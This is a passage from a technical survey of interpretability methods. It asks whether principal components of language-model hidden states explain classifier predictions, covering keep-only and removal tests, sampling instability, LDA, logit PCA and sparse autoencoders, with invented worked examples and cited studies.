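For pretrained BERT, subtracting the mean gave a score of 59.70, and also removing the 12 strongest directions raised it to 69.20. After fine-tuning, removing the strongest directions lowered the score.

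| Directions removed after subtracting the mean | Fine-tuned BERT | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.94 | 81.34 |
| 12 strongest | 82.14 | 79.71 |
| 100 weakest | 84.93 | 81.66 |
| 700 weakest | 82.93 | 78.59 |

The table only partly supports Rajaee and Pilehvar's conclusion that fine-tuned models rely heavily on a few leading directions. In BERT, removing the 12 strongest directions lowered the score more than removing the 700 weakest. But in RoBERTa, removing the 12 strongest lowered the score by 1.6 points, while removing the 700 weakest lowered it by 2.8. Both models kept at least 96% of their score in every row, so most of the information needed to compare sentences seems to be available both in the leading directions and outside them.

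Rajaee and Pilehvar found a much larger loss in another experiment, where they divided the hidden states into 27 clusters, centred each cluster separately, and removed the 12 strongest directions of each. BERT's score fell to 64.43, compared with 80.10 when they centred the clusters without removing any directions. Directions fitted to one region of the space evidently contain information that 12 directions fitted to the whole space miss. The keep-only test runs PCA on all texts at once, so it could miss such local directions, especially if a rare class occupies a small region of its own.

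It is hard to predict how these losses would translate to a classifier, because a similarity score changes a little with every change in the hidden states, while a predicted class changes only when another logit overtakes it. Removing 12 directions might leave every prediction unchanged, or it might stop the classifier from ever predicting a small class.

### Evidence from prompted language models

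Two studies from 2025 kept or altered principal components in language models that classify from labelled examples in a prompt. Unlike in a fine-tuned classifier, the hidden states and output layers of these models have not been fitted to the classes.

In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, one leading direction was sometimes enough for two classes, but not for the six question types in TREC. It was enough mainly in the layers where the hidden states begin to line up with the output weights for the labels. This dependence on the number of classes should carry over to fine-tuned classifiers, since it agrees with the MNLI result for fine-tuned BERT and the geometry behind it applies to any linear output layer. The sizes of the gains and losses may differ, however. When Yang and colleagues removed the labelled examples from the prompt, accuracy fell by about 80%, but a classifier trained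 on the hidden states separated the classes nearly as well as before. The hidden states still contained the answer, but along directions that the output layer did not use. Such a large mismatch is unlikely in a fine-tuned encoder, because it adapts to its own head.

Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on accuracy that helps to explain why overall accuracy is a poor guide to small classes. For every pair of classes j and k, let S_jk be the largest share of their texts that a single straight boundary can put on the correct side. With n texts and m classes,

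accuracy ≤ Σ (n_j + n_k) S_jk / (n(m − 1))

where the sum runs over all pairs and n_j is the number of texts in class j. Large classes dominate the sum. In the invented sample of 950 credit reporting, 30 prepaid card and 20 payday loan complaints, the two pairs that include credit reporting have a combined weight of 97.5%. The pair of rare classes has only 2.5%. If no boundary could tell the rare classes apart, the best rule for that pair would call everything a prepaid card complaint and be right for 30 of the 50. The bound would drop from 100% to only 99%, although the model could no longer recognise both classes.

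This matters for TREC because abbreviation questions are by far its smallest class, and misclassifying all of them would barely lower accuracy. The drop Yang and colleagues saw with one or two directions therefore probably involved the larger classes too, but the overall figures aren't enough to tell which ones.

In *Interpret and Improve In-Context Learning via the Lens of Input-Label Mappings*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) changed the strength of one component without changing the rest of the hidden state. They gave Mistral-7B a prompt with 16 labelled film-review sentences, half positive and half negative. The labels were arbitrary symbols, so the model had to infer their meaning from the examples. They computed the principal components at each layer and passed each component through the output layer to see which words it favoured. At layer 15, the first component favoured "negative",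 "unhappy" and "harsh".

They then added this component to the hidden state at layer 15, in amounts from −10 to 10, and ran the remaining layers. As the amount increased, the logit for the negative label rose and the logit for the positive label fell, both almost linearly and between about 14.3 and 16.5. The two lines crossed near the middle of the range.

With a linear head, the lines must be straight. Here about half of the model's 32 layers came after the change, and any of them could have made the lines curve. The result gives some reason to hope that a component in a middle layer of an encoder can also have a simple effect, but it covers only one component in a two-class task. The amounts are also not in units of the component's natural spread, so it isn't clear how much of this range real sentences would cover.

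Sun and colleagues also looked for the six TREC question types among the components, again by the words that each component favoured.

| Question type | Layer and component | Words it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Layer 16, first | "definition", "definitions" |
| Location | Layer 16, second | "location", "maps", "GPS" |
| Number | Layer 16, third | "dates", "calendar", "year" |
| Human | Layer 16, eighth | "scientists", "physics", "universal" |
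| Entity | Layer 19, fifth | "leaf", "galax", "Academy" |
| Abbreviation | Not found | |

These results are only weak evidence that the early components represent the common classes and that no component represents the rarest. The words for "human" and "entity" match their classes only loosely, and a component associated with the word "location" may still fail to make the model answer "location". Sun and colleagues did not feed the components back one at a time, count predictions for each question type, or report the mix of question types on which they fitted PCA. The abbreviation class may lack an identifiable component because it had few examples, because its component has no recognisable words, or because it shares its directions with other classes.

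For the film reviews, a later component at layer 15 favoured "positive", "praise" and "warm", so words for the two classes appeared on different components even though the prompt contained as many examples of one class as of the other. Unequal class sizes are therefore not the only possible reason for this separation.

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues kept only the ten leading components of the last token's hidden state at layer 19 and ran the remaining layers. Mistral-7B's average accuracy on four two-class tasks rose from 69.19% to 73.50% with digits as labels, and by about 2.5 points with meaningful labels. Llama3-8B improved in seven of eight comparisons and got slightly worse in one. Yang and colleagues found similar gains with ten directions when they skipped the later layers, so the benefit does not depend on skipping them. However, Sun and colleagues left the other tokens'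 hidden states intact, so the later layers could have recovered some of the discarded information from them.

### What each experiment changed

The table uses "trained head" for a head that learned together with the encoder and stayed unchanged during the test.

| Study | Model and task | Kept, removed or scaled | Source of the prediction | Results for each class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matton and de Oliveira | Fine-tuned BERT; 2, 4 and 14 classes | Kept five components, or one or more coordinates | New linear classifier | No |
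| Zhou and colleagues | Fine-tuned encoders; GLUE tasks | Nothing; measured each component's share of logit variance | Trained head | No |
| Rajaee and Pilehvar | Fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa; sentence similarity | Removed the 12 strongest, 100 weakest or 700 weakest directions | Cosine similarity | Task has no classes |
| Rudman and colleagues | Eight fine-tuned models; 2 classes | Kept one coordinate | New threshold | No |
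| *Few Dimensions are Enough* | Fine-tuned BERT; mostly 2 or 3 classes | Kept two or three coordinates | Trained head | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Prompted Llama2-70B; 2, 3 and 6 classes | Kept one, two, five or ten leading directions | Language model's output layer | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Prompted Mistral-7B; mostly 2 classes | Scaled one component; kept ten components | Remaining layers and output layer | Logits for both labels when scaling; no recall |

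## Whether variance ranks components by their use

Analysts usually start the keep-only test with the component that has the largest variance. This makes sense if the components with the most variance also determine the predictions, but PCA doesn't guarantee that, because it computes the components without using the head's weights.

### How much a component moves a margin

With a linear head, the margin of class i over class j is a constant plus the sum of z_k(s_ik − s_jk) over all components, where s_ik is the slope of class i on component k. The component scores are uncorrelated over the texts used for PCA, so the variances of these terms add up. Component k therefore contributes

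λ_k (s_ik − s_jk)²

to the variance of the margin. The eigenvalue λ_k measures the spread of the scores, and the squared difference measures how strongly the head responds to them. If two classes have the same slope on a component, it contributes nothing to their margin, however large its eigenvalue.

The table uses invented numbers for the complaint classifier. The columns headed "difference" give the gap between the two classes' slopes.

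| Component | Eigenvalue | Difference, credit reporting and prepaid card | Variance added | Difference, prepaid card and payday loan | Variance added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.0 | 9.00 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

Component 1 accounts for 96% of the variation in the first margin, and component 3 for 96% of the variation in the second. Component 2 has four times the variance of component 3 but hardly affects either margin. The components' order of importance depends on which two classes the analyst wants to tell apart.

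Zhou and colleagues found that the first component accounted for over 90% of the logit variance in fine-tuned encoders. This suggests that ranking components by variance often puts the most used one first, but it doesn't show that the rest of the ranking is right.

The formula has a weakness for rare classes because it counts every text. The margin between prepaid cards and payday loans also varies among credit reporting complaints, where it decides nothing. Restricting the calculation to the two rare classes would help, but component scores can be correlated within such a subset, and then the contributions no longer add up. A large variance can also be noise that makes the margin less reliable. A better measure for a particular pair of classes is

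(z̄_ik − z̄_jk)(s_ik − s_jk)

where z̄_ik is the average score of class i's texts on component k. Summed over all components, this gives exactly the difference between the average margin on class i's texts and the average margin on class j's texts. A negative value means that the component works against the distinction.

Output layers can considerably change the relative size of effects. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, studied six language models on English words such as "walk" that can be a noun or a verb. They averaged the hidden states for each word in each class and split the variation among these averages into parts due to the word, the noun–verb difference shared by all the words, and the specific combination of word and class. At the deepest layer, the shared noun–verb difference made up 4.9% to 9.5% of this variation across the six models. After the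 output layer converted the hidden states into logits, the shared difference made up 12.1% to 14.6%. The output layer seems to respond strongly to a direction with little variance.

The same comparison gave a different result for grammatical subjects and objects, where the share changed by at most 1.3 percentage points in five models and fell from 7.8% to 2.6% in the sixth. An analyst therefore has to calculate the output layer's effect in each case.

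### When one component has nearly all the variance

Massive activations in the middle layers of language models are an extreme case. They are unusually large values in a few coordinates of the hidden state at a few token positions. Early feed-forward modules produce these values, which often depend little on the text. The tokens that carry them become attention sinks, attracting attention from other positions regardless of content.

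PCA can assign most of the variance in hidden states to the first component. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted PCA to tokens from the middle layer of several language models. The first component accounted for 93.4% of the variance in Pythia-160M, 97.0% in GPT-2 and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The lowest figure was 70%, in Gemma-2-9B.

The models use the first component to help direct attention, which has little to do with what a text is about. A rank-1 reconstruction from this component would preserve 93.4% of the variance in Pythia-160M but probably lose most of the content.

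A high explained variance can therefore hide a poor reconstruction. Suppose the first component holds a share w_1 of the variance and a reconstruction reproduces that component almost perfectly. The unexplained share of the remaining variance is then about

1 / (1 − w_1)

times the unexplained share of the total. For Pythia-160M the factor is 15. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's reconstructions explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

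The first component's share of the variance depends on the layer and on which tokens are included. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 93% to 94% in the early and middle blocks that Delisle and Tan tested, but only 11% in the last of the model's 24 blocks. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text reduced the share from 97% to 3%. Doing the same in Qwen-2.5-7B hardly changed the share, which was still 99.7%.

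A component's share of the variance also depends on whether the hidden states are normalised. In one set of GPT-2 reconstructions, the share of variance left unexplained outside the first component was 10.9 times the share left unexplained overall. Centring and rescaling each token's vector reduced this ratio to 1.03. Language models apply a similar normalisation before most of their modules process the hidden state, so the raw variance exaggerates how much of the first component reaches those modules.

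A keep-only test on the final classification token is less prone to this problem, because it uses only one position per text and is done at the end of the network. But an analyst who fits PCA to every token at a middle layer should check whether the first component mainly separates token positions.

### Accuracy by component rank

Two studies report accuracy for individual components, and neither finds a consistent drop from each component to the next. Accuracy would drop this way if variance ranked components by the information they contain about a class.

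In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested whether Llama-2-7B represents statements as true or false. They used pairs of inputs that differ in truth, such as a sentence about the colour of grass that ends in either "green" or "blue". They subtracted one hidden state in each pair from the other, ran PCA on the differences, and classified the statements with one component at a time. They did this at both the answer word and the full stop after it. The table shows six of their 18 results.

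| Dataset and position | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 | Component 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, answer word | 99% | 63% | 55% | 41% | 55% |
| Cities, full stop | 51% | 97% | 58% | 46% | 59% |
| Amazon reviews, full stop | 53% | 92% | 49% | 54% | 50% |
| Comparisons, full stop | 56% | 52% | 56% | 94% | 55% |
| Film reviews, full stop | 87% | 51% | 52% | 49% | 53% |
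| Causes and effects, answer word | 54% | 71% | 52% | 60% | 50% |

The first component was the most accurate, or tied for most accurate, in 11 of the 18 cases. When it failed, it often did no better than guessing, while a later component was nearly perfect. For statements about which country a city is in, the information shifted from the first component at the answer word to the second at the full stop.

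Schouten and Bloem suggest that the first component fails when it follows a direction with high overall variance, whether or not that variance relates to truth. They therefore looked for directions along which the paired differences vary more than the hidden states do. At the full stop, this raised accuracy to 99% for cities, 93% for Amazon reviews and 93% for comparisons.

Their method did not help with the cause-and-effect examples, where the leading direction was only 53% accurate at the answer word. Answers about unpleasant events scored highest on this direction and answers about pleasant events scored lowest, so it seemed to represent sentiment. The second direction identified the true answer with 70% accuracy. Even a method designed to isolate a class difference can rank another difference first if the examples differ in more than one way.

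In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied whether a language model's hidden states reveal that it saw a passage during training. They ran each model with and without the passage in its prompt and calculated the difference between the two hidden states at every layer. They took the score of this difference on one component per layer and combined the scores in a logistic regression. They measured the regression's performance by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random passage from before the training cutoff above a random later one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

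In Mistral-7B, the AUC rose from 0.825 with each layer's first component to 0.963 with the fifth, then fell to 0.903 with the seventh. In Qwen2.5-14B, all seven components gave AUCs between 0.941 and 0.968. The seventh gave the highest, but it was only 0.020 above the first, about the size of the variation between test splits. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first component gave the highest AUC, 0.957.

Both studies used general language models and trained components on differences between hidden states, so they show where information lies but not whether a classification head uses it. In a fine-tuned classifier, training adjusts the encoder to suit the head, which should make a component's variance a better guide to how much the head uses it. The results are still a good reason to test later components too. If the keep-only test finds no trace of a rare class in the first component, the fourth or fifth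 may recover it.

### How sampling rotates the components

Components also depend on which texts are in the sample. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, the hidden states spread almost equally in every direction of the plane the two components span, and a small change in the sample can rotate the components within that plane.

Suppose two components have variances λ_1 and λ_2, and a new sample adds a covariance e between their scores. The components then rotate by an angle θ, where

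tan 2θ = 2e / (λ_1 − λ_2)

A covariance e of 0.1 rotates the components by 1.4° when the variances are 5 and 1, and by 22.5° when they are 5 and 4.8.

Chandler Davis and William Kahan proved a general limit on such rotations in 1970. In a common later form, it reads

sin θ ≤ 2‖Ŝ − S‖ / min(λ_{k−1} − λ_k, λ_k − λ_{k+1})

where S is the original covariance matrix, Ŝ is the new one, and ‖Ŝ − S‖ is the largest change in variance along any single direction. The denominator is the eigenvalue gap, the distance from λ_k to its nearest neighbour. For the first component, only the gap to the second counts. In words, a component can't turn far if the change in the covariance matrix is small compared with the eigenvalue gap. In the two examples the bound is 2.9° and 90°, so it is cautious in the first case and useless in the second.

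For roughly normally distributed scores, the sampling error of an eigenvalue λ_k estimated from n texts is about λ_k√(2/n), which is 4.5% of its value with 1,000 texts and 14% with 100. An analyst should be suspicious of any two neighbouring components whose eigenvalues differ by less than this error.

A small rotation can greatly change per-class recall. In the earlier calculation with two majority and two minority classes, v_2 separated the minority classes from each other, with a variance of 0.045, and v_3 separated majority from minority classes, with a variance of 0.035. On v_2 alone, recall was 100% for both minority classes. If v_2 turns by 5° towards v_3, recall stays at 100% for the first minority class but drops to 0% for the second, because the classifier assigns all its texts to a majority class. Turning v_2 the other way swaps the two recalls. A 5° rotation requires a correlation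 of only about 0.02 between the scores on v_2 and v_3, and chance correlations of 0.03 are typical in samples of 1,000 texts.

The classifier itself doesn't change at all in this example. Its predictions from v_2 and v_3 together don't change either, because the plane that contains both components stays the same. When two components have similar eigenvalues, the more reliable test is therefore to keep both:

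μ + z_2 v_2 + z_3 v_3

A bootstrap shows how much of this instability affects a particular result:

1. Draw texts at random from the PCA sample, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original.
2. Fit PCA again. Match each new component to the original component with which it has the largest absolute cosine similarity, and flip its sign if the cosine is negative.
3. Repeat the keep-only test on the same held-out texts, using the new mean and components.
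4. Do this a few hundred times, and record the range of the cosines and of each class's recall.

Random drawing lets the number of texts per class vary, as it would in a new sample. An analyst who chose a fixed mix, such as equal numbers from each class, should draw separately within each class. Near-duplicate complaints should be drawn as a group because they don't provide independent evidence. Delisle and Tan followed the same principle by resampling whole articles instead of individual tokens.

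A bootstrap can't create new kinds of text. If the sample has only 20 payday loan complaints, every bootstrap sample draws its payday loan complaints from those 20, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the bootstrap estimate.

### Matching components between training runs

The bootstrap leaves the trained model unchanged, but a second training run can change both the order and the directions of the components. Component 2 of one classifier may correspond to component 3 of another, or to a mixture of several. Comparing components by number alone would then make two similar classifiers look different.

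Cosine similarity works only if each coordinate means the same thing in both models. This is a reasonable assumption for two classifiers fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, but not for two encoders trained from scratch. A safer method is to run both models on the same texts, correlate their component scores, and pair the components with the highest absolute correlations, using each component once. If a component has no good match, regressing its scores on those of several components from the other model can show whether its information is spread across them.

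Some evidence suggests that directions persist across fine-tuning runs. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of questions about invented names, one set after another. They averaged the hidden states for the names from each set. In a two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay roughly on a straight line in the order of training. The lines from four separate runs were nearly parallel, although each run used different names and a different test question.

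Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the direction may already have existed in the checkpoint all four runs started from, and they would not expect the same agreement between models trained from scratch. They built the axis from differences between averages, which included data from two of the four runs, so the study doesn't show that principal components match equally well.

The slopes may differ even when the scores match, because each run usually starts from a different random head. An analyst should therefore match the components before comparing their slopes and per-class recall.

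### Directions based on class labels

Several methods choose directions by a criterion other than total variance. In the table, m is the number of classes, and W̃ is the head's weight matrix with the average row subtracted from each row, which leaves only the differences between classes.

| Method | Direction | Information used | Number of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Eigenvectors of S | Hidden states | Up to 768 |
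| Class-mean difference | μ_i − μ_j | Hidden states and labels | One per pair of classes |
| Linear discriminant analysis | S_W⁻¹(μ_i − μ_j) for two classes | Hidden states and labels | At most m − 1 |
| PCA of the logits | Eigenvectors of W̃SW̃ᵀ | Hidden states and head | At most m − 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learned in training | Hidden states, sometimes also predictions | Chosen by the analyst |

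The simplest alternative is the difference between the two class means, whose expected direction doesn't depend on the size of the classes. When Yu and colleagues used it instead of the first principal component, the AUC rose from 0.957 to 0.981 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.947 to 0.974 in Qwen2.5-14B and from 0.825 to 0.969 in Mistral-7B. These gains may be too high, because the 100 passages used to compute the directions were among the 250 used to evaluate them. This overlap favours the difference in means, which is computed using the labels, over the principal component, which is not.

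Class size affects the precision of the mean. Suppose the mean of a rare class lies 10 units from that of a common one, and the variance within the class is 1 in each of 768 directions. With 20 texts, the expected squared error of the rare class's mean is 768/20 = 38.4, so the estimated difference typically points about 32° away from the true one. With 200 texts, the angle falls to about 11°. Unlike principal components, the differences between several pairs of classes also overlap, so their contributions can't simply be added up.

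One mean difference may not contain all the information about a class. Houghton and colleagues removed the average noun–verb difference from every hidden state, then trained a probe to distinguish each word's noun uses from its verb uses. The probe was still 90% accurate on one large model and 94% on another, against 50% for guessing. The difference between noun and verb uses evidently varies from word to word. Similarly, payday loan complaints about fees may differ from other fee complaints along one direction, while payday loan complaints about harassment differ from other harassment complaints along another.

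The probe accuracy also doesn't prove that the model uses the information. In an experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, probes could tell names learned in the first stage from names learned in the last with over 90% accuracy. After 30 more passes through all the data in mixed order, the probes were still about 63% accurate on the random names, although the extra training didn't reward keeping the distinction. The researchers suggest that the distinction may have remained because training didn't favor removing it.

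Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) takes the variation within classes into account. It looks for the direction v with the largest ratio

vᵀS_B v / vᵀS_W v

of between-class to within-class variance. For two classes the solution is S_W⁻¹(μ_i − μ_j), which gives less weight to noisy coordinates. Suppose the class means differ by (2, 2), and the within-class variances are 4 and 1. The LDA direction is then proportional to (0.5, 2). Along it, the class means are 2.24 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.79 along the mean difference.

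For a 768-number hidden state, S_W⁻¹ doesn't exist with fewer than 768 texts and is unreliable without many more. The usual remedy is to shrink S_W towards a simpler matrix, but the analyst then has to decide how much to shrink it. Yu and colleagues name LDA as a possible improvement on PCA but don't report testing it.

LDA also fits poorly with the keep-only test. Schouten and Bloem distinguish the direction that best separates two classes from the direction in which a hidden state must move to change class. The two coincide only in special cases. In the example above, LDA gives the better boundary, but moving along (0.5, 2) from one class mean doesn't lead to the other. A reconstruction μ + zv along the LDA direction can therefore miss both class means. This makes the mean difference more suitable for rebuilding hidden states, though LDA is better for finding out what a new classifier could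 do.

### PCA of the logits

To rank directions by their effect on the head, an analyst can apply PCA to the logits. The analyst first subtracts each text's average logit, which leaves the prediction unchanged. The covariance matrix of the adjusted logits is W̃SW̃ᵀ, and each of its eigenvectors q_k is a pattern across the classes, such as a higher logit for credit reporting and lower logits for both other classes. To predict from one pattern alone, the analyst multiplies it by the text's score on it, adds the result to the mean logits, and takes the class with the highest total.

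Three classes give only two patterns, which together reproduce every prediction exactly. A direction that doesn't affect the head's output, such as one related only to text length, is left out regardless of its variance.

PCA of the logits doesn't solve the problem of rare classes. In the earlier example, one component added a variance of 4 to a common class's logit and another added 0.25 to a rare class's logit, so PCA would still rank the common class's component first. Giving each class equal weight, as in balanced PCA, reduces this effect.

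The method also misses any information in the hidden states that the head doesn't use. If a classifier never predicts payday loans, PCA of the logits can't show whether the encoder failed to represent them or the head failed to use its representation. The method applies only directly before a linear head, because at earlier layers no single matrix W maps the hidden state to the logits.

### Sparse autoencoders and ClassifSAE

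A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each hidden state from a few learned features, each with its own direction. It computes an activation for every feature from the hidden state, and the common TopK version keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. The reconstruction is a constant vector plus the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its activation. The directions don't have to be perpendicular, and different texts can use different ones. A rare class can therefore have its own feature even if that feature explains little of the total variance.

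*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* adapts this method to classifiers under the name ClassifSAE. It trains on one hidden state per text (for BERT, the classification token's final hidden state) and makes two changes to the standard design.

First, a small classifier trains together with the autoencoder, learning to reproduce the original model's predicted labels from only a selected group of features. This concentrates class information in that group, while the remaining features help reconstruct everything else.

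The other change is a penalty on features that are active too often. With the setting used in the experiments, a feature may be active on 10% of a training batch without penalty. Beyond that, the training loss increases with the size of the extra activations. The complete loss is

λ_1 L_reconstruction + λ_2 L_classifier + λ_3 L_activation

where the three λ's are weights that the analyst chooses, not eigenvalues. If 95% of complaints concern credit reporting, about ten features must share that class to avoid the penalty, while a single feature can cover all the payday loan complaints. The method therefore favours dividing common classes into subtopics. On news texts, for example, it found one feature for technology companies and another for computer security and spam.

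The experiments covered seven models and four datasets: news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and tweet sentiment. Each method had to find 20 features. The table gives the results for BERT, averaged over the four datasets.

| Method | Predictions kept | Predictions changed by removing one feature | Similarity of texts | Texts on which a feature is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 99.5% | 2.5% | 0.01 | 100% |
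| ConceptSHAP | 96.5% | 6.6% | 0.25 | 37.6% |
| HI-Concept | 99.3% | 29.7% | 0.18 | 39.2% |
| TopK autoencoder | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.31 | 20.4% |
| ClassifSAE | 97.7% | 9.9% | 0.45 | 9.5% |

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose scores are statistically independent. ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept learn directions using the model's own outputs. The first column of results gives a keep-only test on all 20 features together, measured as the share of texts whose predicted label stays the same when the reconstruction replaces the hidden state. The second counts the labels that change when a feature is removed, only among texts on which that feature is active. The third uses a separate sentence encoder to compare those texts, on a scale adjusted for each dataset. A higher value suggests that the feature has a more consistent meaning.

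ClassifSAE had the most consistent features in six of the seven models, including BERT. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where ConceptSHAP scored 0.39 and ClassifSAE 0.37. But HI-Concept's features had three times as much effect on BERT's predictions as ClassifSAE's, partly because HI-Concept's training directly rewards such an effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, ClassifSAE's features had the larger effect, at 17.6% compared with 7.3% for HI-Concept. ClassifSAE was also faster to train, since it doesn't need to run the classifier's remaining layers. On the news dataset, it took about two and a half minutes for BERT, compared with 11 for HI-Concept.

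The ICA result is also relevant to PCA because standard ICA software first reduces the data to the leading principal components and then rotates them. If the ICA baseline used this procedure, the 20 leading components of BERT's hidden states preserved 99.5% of its predictions. PCA would then already be good enough for reconstruction, and ClassifSAE's benefit would be features that are easier to interpret.

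The second column suggests that the removal test would be more useful if the effect were reported separately for each true class. If a feature is active on 1% of texts and removing it changes the label of every one of them, the effect is 1% averaged over all texts but 100% among the texts that have the feature. PCA has no natural group of active texts, because principal component scores are almost never exactly zero, but grouping texts by true class serves the same purpose.

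The published averages don't show how well ClassifSAE preserves rare classes. In the invented sample of 1,000 complaints, a reconstruction could keep 97.7% of the predictions and still change the prediction for every payday loan complaint.

ClassifSAE also requires many more choices than PCA, including the number of features, the activation limit and the weights in the loss. It needs roughly 10,000 to 100,000 training texts, and its results depend on a random starting point. PCA always gives the same components for the same data, apart from their signs and any ties between eigenvalues.

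Delisle and Tan found that this randomness can be severe in language models whose first component dominates. They ranked the features of TopK autoencoders by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they removed each one. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no close match in a second training run on the same data, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. This happens because many different groups of features can add up to the same dominant direction.

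Subtracting the first principal component before training and adding it back afterwards largely fixed the instability. In the affected models, the share of top features with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In the last block of Pythia-1.4B, where the first component held only 11% of the variance, 96% of top features matched without this step. ClassifSAE works on the last or second-to-last layer, so it may avoid the worst of the instability, but an analyst should still train it several times and report only the features that recur.

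## Whether a single-component reading explains the model

Suppose an analyst keeps only component 3 of the complaint classifier, and the head still correctly labels 24 of 30 payday loan complaints. It is tempting to call component 3 "the payday loan component". That name rests on four claims:

1. The head predicts payday loans from component 3 alone.
2. So component 3 contains information about payday loans.
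3. So the full model uses component 3 to recognise payday loans.
4. So component 3 stands for something people can name, such as short-term borrowing.

Only the first claim is a direct result of the keep-only test. Each of the others could be false even if the claims before it are true.

### Does the component contain information about the class?

The analyst has to compare the recall of 80% with the share of other complaints that the head also labels as payday loans. Only the component score varies between reconstructions, so any difference between these shares must come from the scores. If the difference appears on held-out texts and is larger than chance would produce, component 3 contains information that separates payday loans from the rest. This is the safest inference in the argument, although the information may concern something that merely accompanies payday loans, such as the language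 of the complaint.

A component with zero recall for a class can still carry information about that class. It can contribute much of the class's lead over one other class without ever ranking it first, as component 1 did for class C in the three-class example.

### Does the model use it?

The keep-only test measures whether a component is sufficient for the answer when all the others are set to their means. The removal test measures how much the model depends on the component, by checking whether it still gets the answer without it. The two tests can disagree in either direction. The table gives invented margins of payday loan over credit reporting for three complaints, leaving out prepaid cards. A positive total means that the head predicts payday loan.

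| Case | Mean | Component 3 | All other components | Full model | Component 3 only | Without component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | −2 | +3 | +3 | +4 | +1 | +1 |
| Joint | −4 | +3 | +3 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Single source | −2 | +5 | 0 | +3 | +3 | −2 |

In the redundant case, component 3 is sufficient but the model doesn't depend on it. In the joint case, the reverse is true. The tests of sufficiency and dependence agree only in the last case.

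The model may use component 3 even if removing it leaves the label unchanged. In the redundant case, removing any one component leaves the label unchanged, so a test that looked only at labels would suggest that the model uses none of them. Directly before a linear head, component 3's contribution is added to the margin of every text, whether or not it decides the label. Without component 3, the redundant complaint's margin drops from 4 to 1, so a small change in wording could now change its label. The removal test should therefore record margins and sometimes remove several components together.

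At earlier layers, removing a component can also understate how much the model depends on it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence that language models have backup parts, normally inactive, that take over when an analyst disables another part. A linear head has no later layers that could compensate.

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) tested whether components that separate languages are sufficient and whether the model depends on them. Earlier work had shown that probes can often read the language of a text from a model's hidden states, but not that the model uses this information to choose its output language. At each layer, Srivastav computed 150 principal components from sentences in two languages and picked the one whose scores differed most between the languages, relative to their spread.

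Adding a multiple of this component at layer 18 of the 24-layer Qwen 3.5-2B switched its output from English to Chinese. Chinese characters made up 99.4% of the output, but only 2.7% when Srivastav added a random direction of the same length. In the opposite direction, the share of Chinese characters fell to 0.1%, against 86.6% for the random direction. This is good evidence that the component can control the language.

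Srivastav also ran a removal test, in a setting where the model normally produced 89.0% Chinese characters. Removing the component at early and middle layers hardly changed that, but removing it at the last layer cut the share to 17.6%. Srivastav interprets this as a fallback to English and doesn't claim that the model needs this one direction to represent language.

The answer also depends on whether the analyst compares the wording of the model's responses or their meaning. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) removed leading components at layer 12 of a Llama 2 chat model as it answered multiple-choice questions. Without the first component, only 17% of the responses stayed word for word the same, but 87% kept their meaning, so the model depended on the component much more for wording than for meaning. Most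 of the changes affected stock openings such as "Sure! Here is the response".

When Liu and colleagues removed the first three components, the model began to give a reason for each answer option. Removing ten had little further effect, and the same removals at layer 6 or 20 did not affect the final answers. They infer that the second and third components help turn reasons into a conclusion. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the evidence about format because they removed the components as a group and compared only example responses.

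### Hidden states unlike any real text

A rank-1 reconstruction sets 767 component scores to zero at once, which never happens with a real complaint. If the hidden states had a variance of 1 in each of 768 directions, real texts would lie about 28 units from the mean, and reconstructions would typically lie within one or two. Layers that have only processed states far from the mean may respond to states this close to it in ways they don't respond to real texts.

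This can greatly distort the result when a nonlinear layer follows. Suppose that on payday loan complaints, the other components contribute 3 to the input of one tanh unit in the pooler, and component 3 contributes 1. In the full model, component 3 raises the unit's output from tanh(3) = 0.995 to tanh(4) = 0.999. If the other components contribute 0 at their means, component 3 raises the unit's output in the reconstruction from 0 to tanh(1) = 0.76. The keep-only test then overstates the component's effect by a factor of about 180.

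Layer normalisation can exaggerate a component too, because it stretches a shortened vector back to the usual length. Suppose a hidden state has perpendicular parts of length 2 from the mean, 1 from the component and 10 from everything else. After normalisation, the component's length is 0.10 of the vector's length in the full state and 0.45 in the reconstruction, which keeps only the mean and the component.

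The problem extends beyond PCA. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that several common ways of altering hidden states produce vectors outside the model's natural range. Some of these departures are harmless, but others activate pathways that real inputs don't use. The paper proposes a training method that keeps altered states closer to natural ones, but no general test for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

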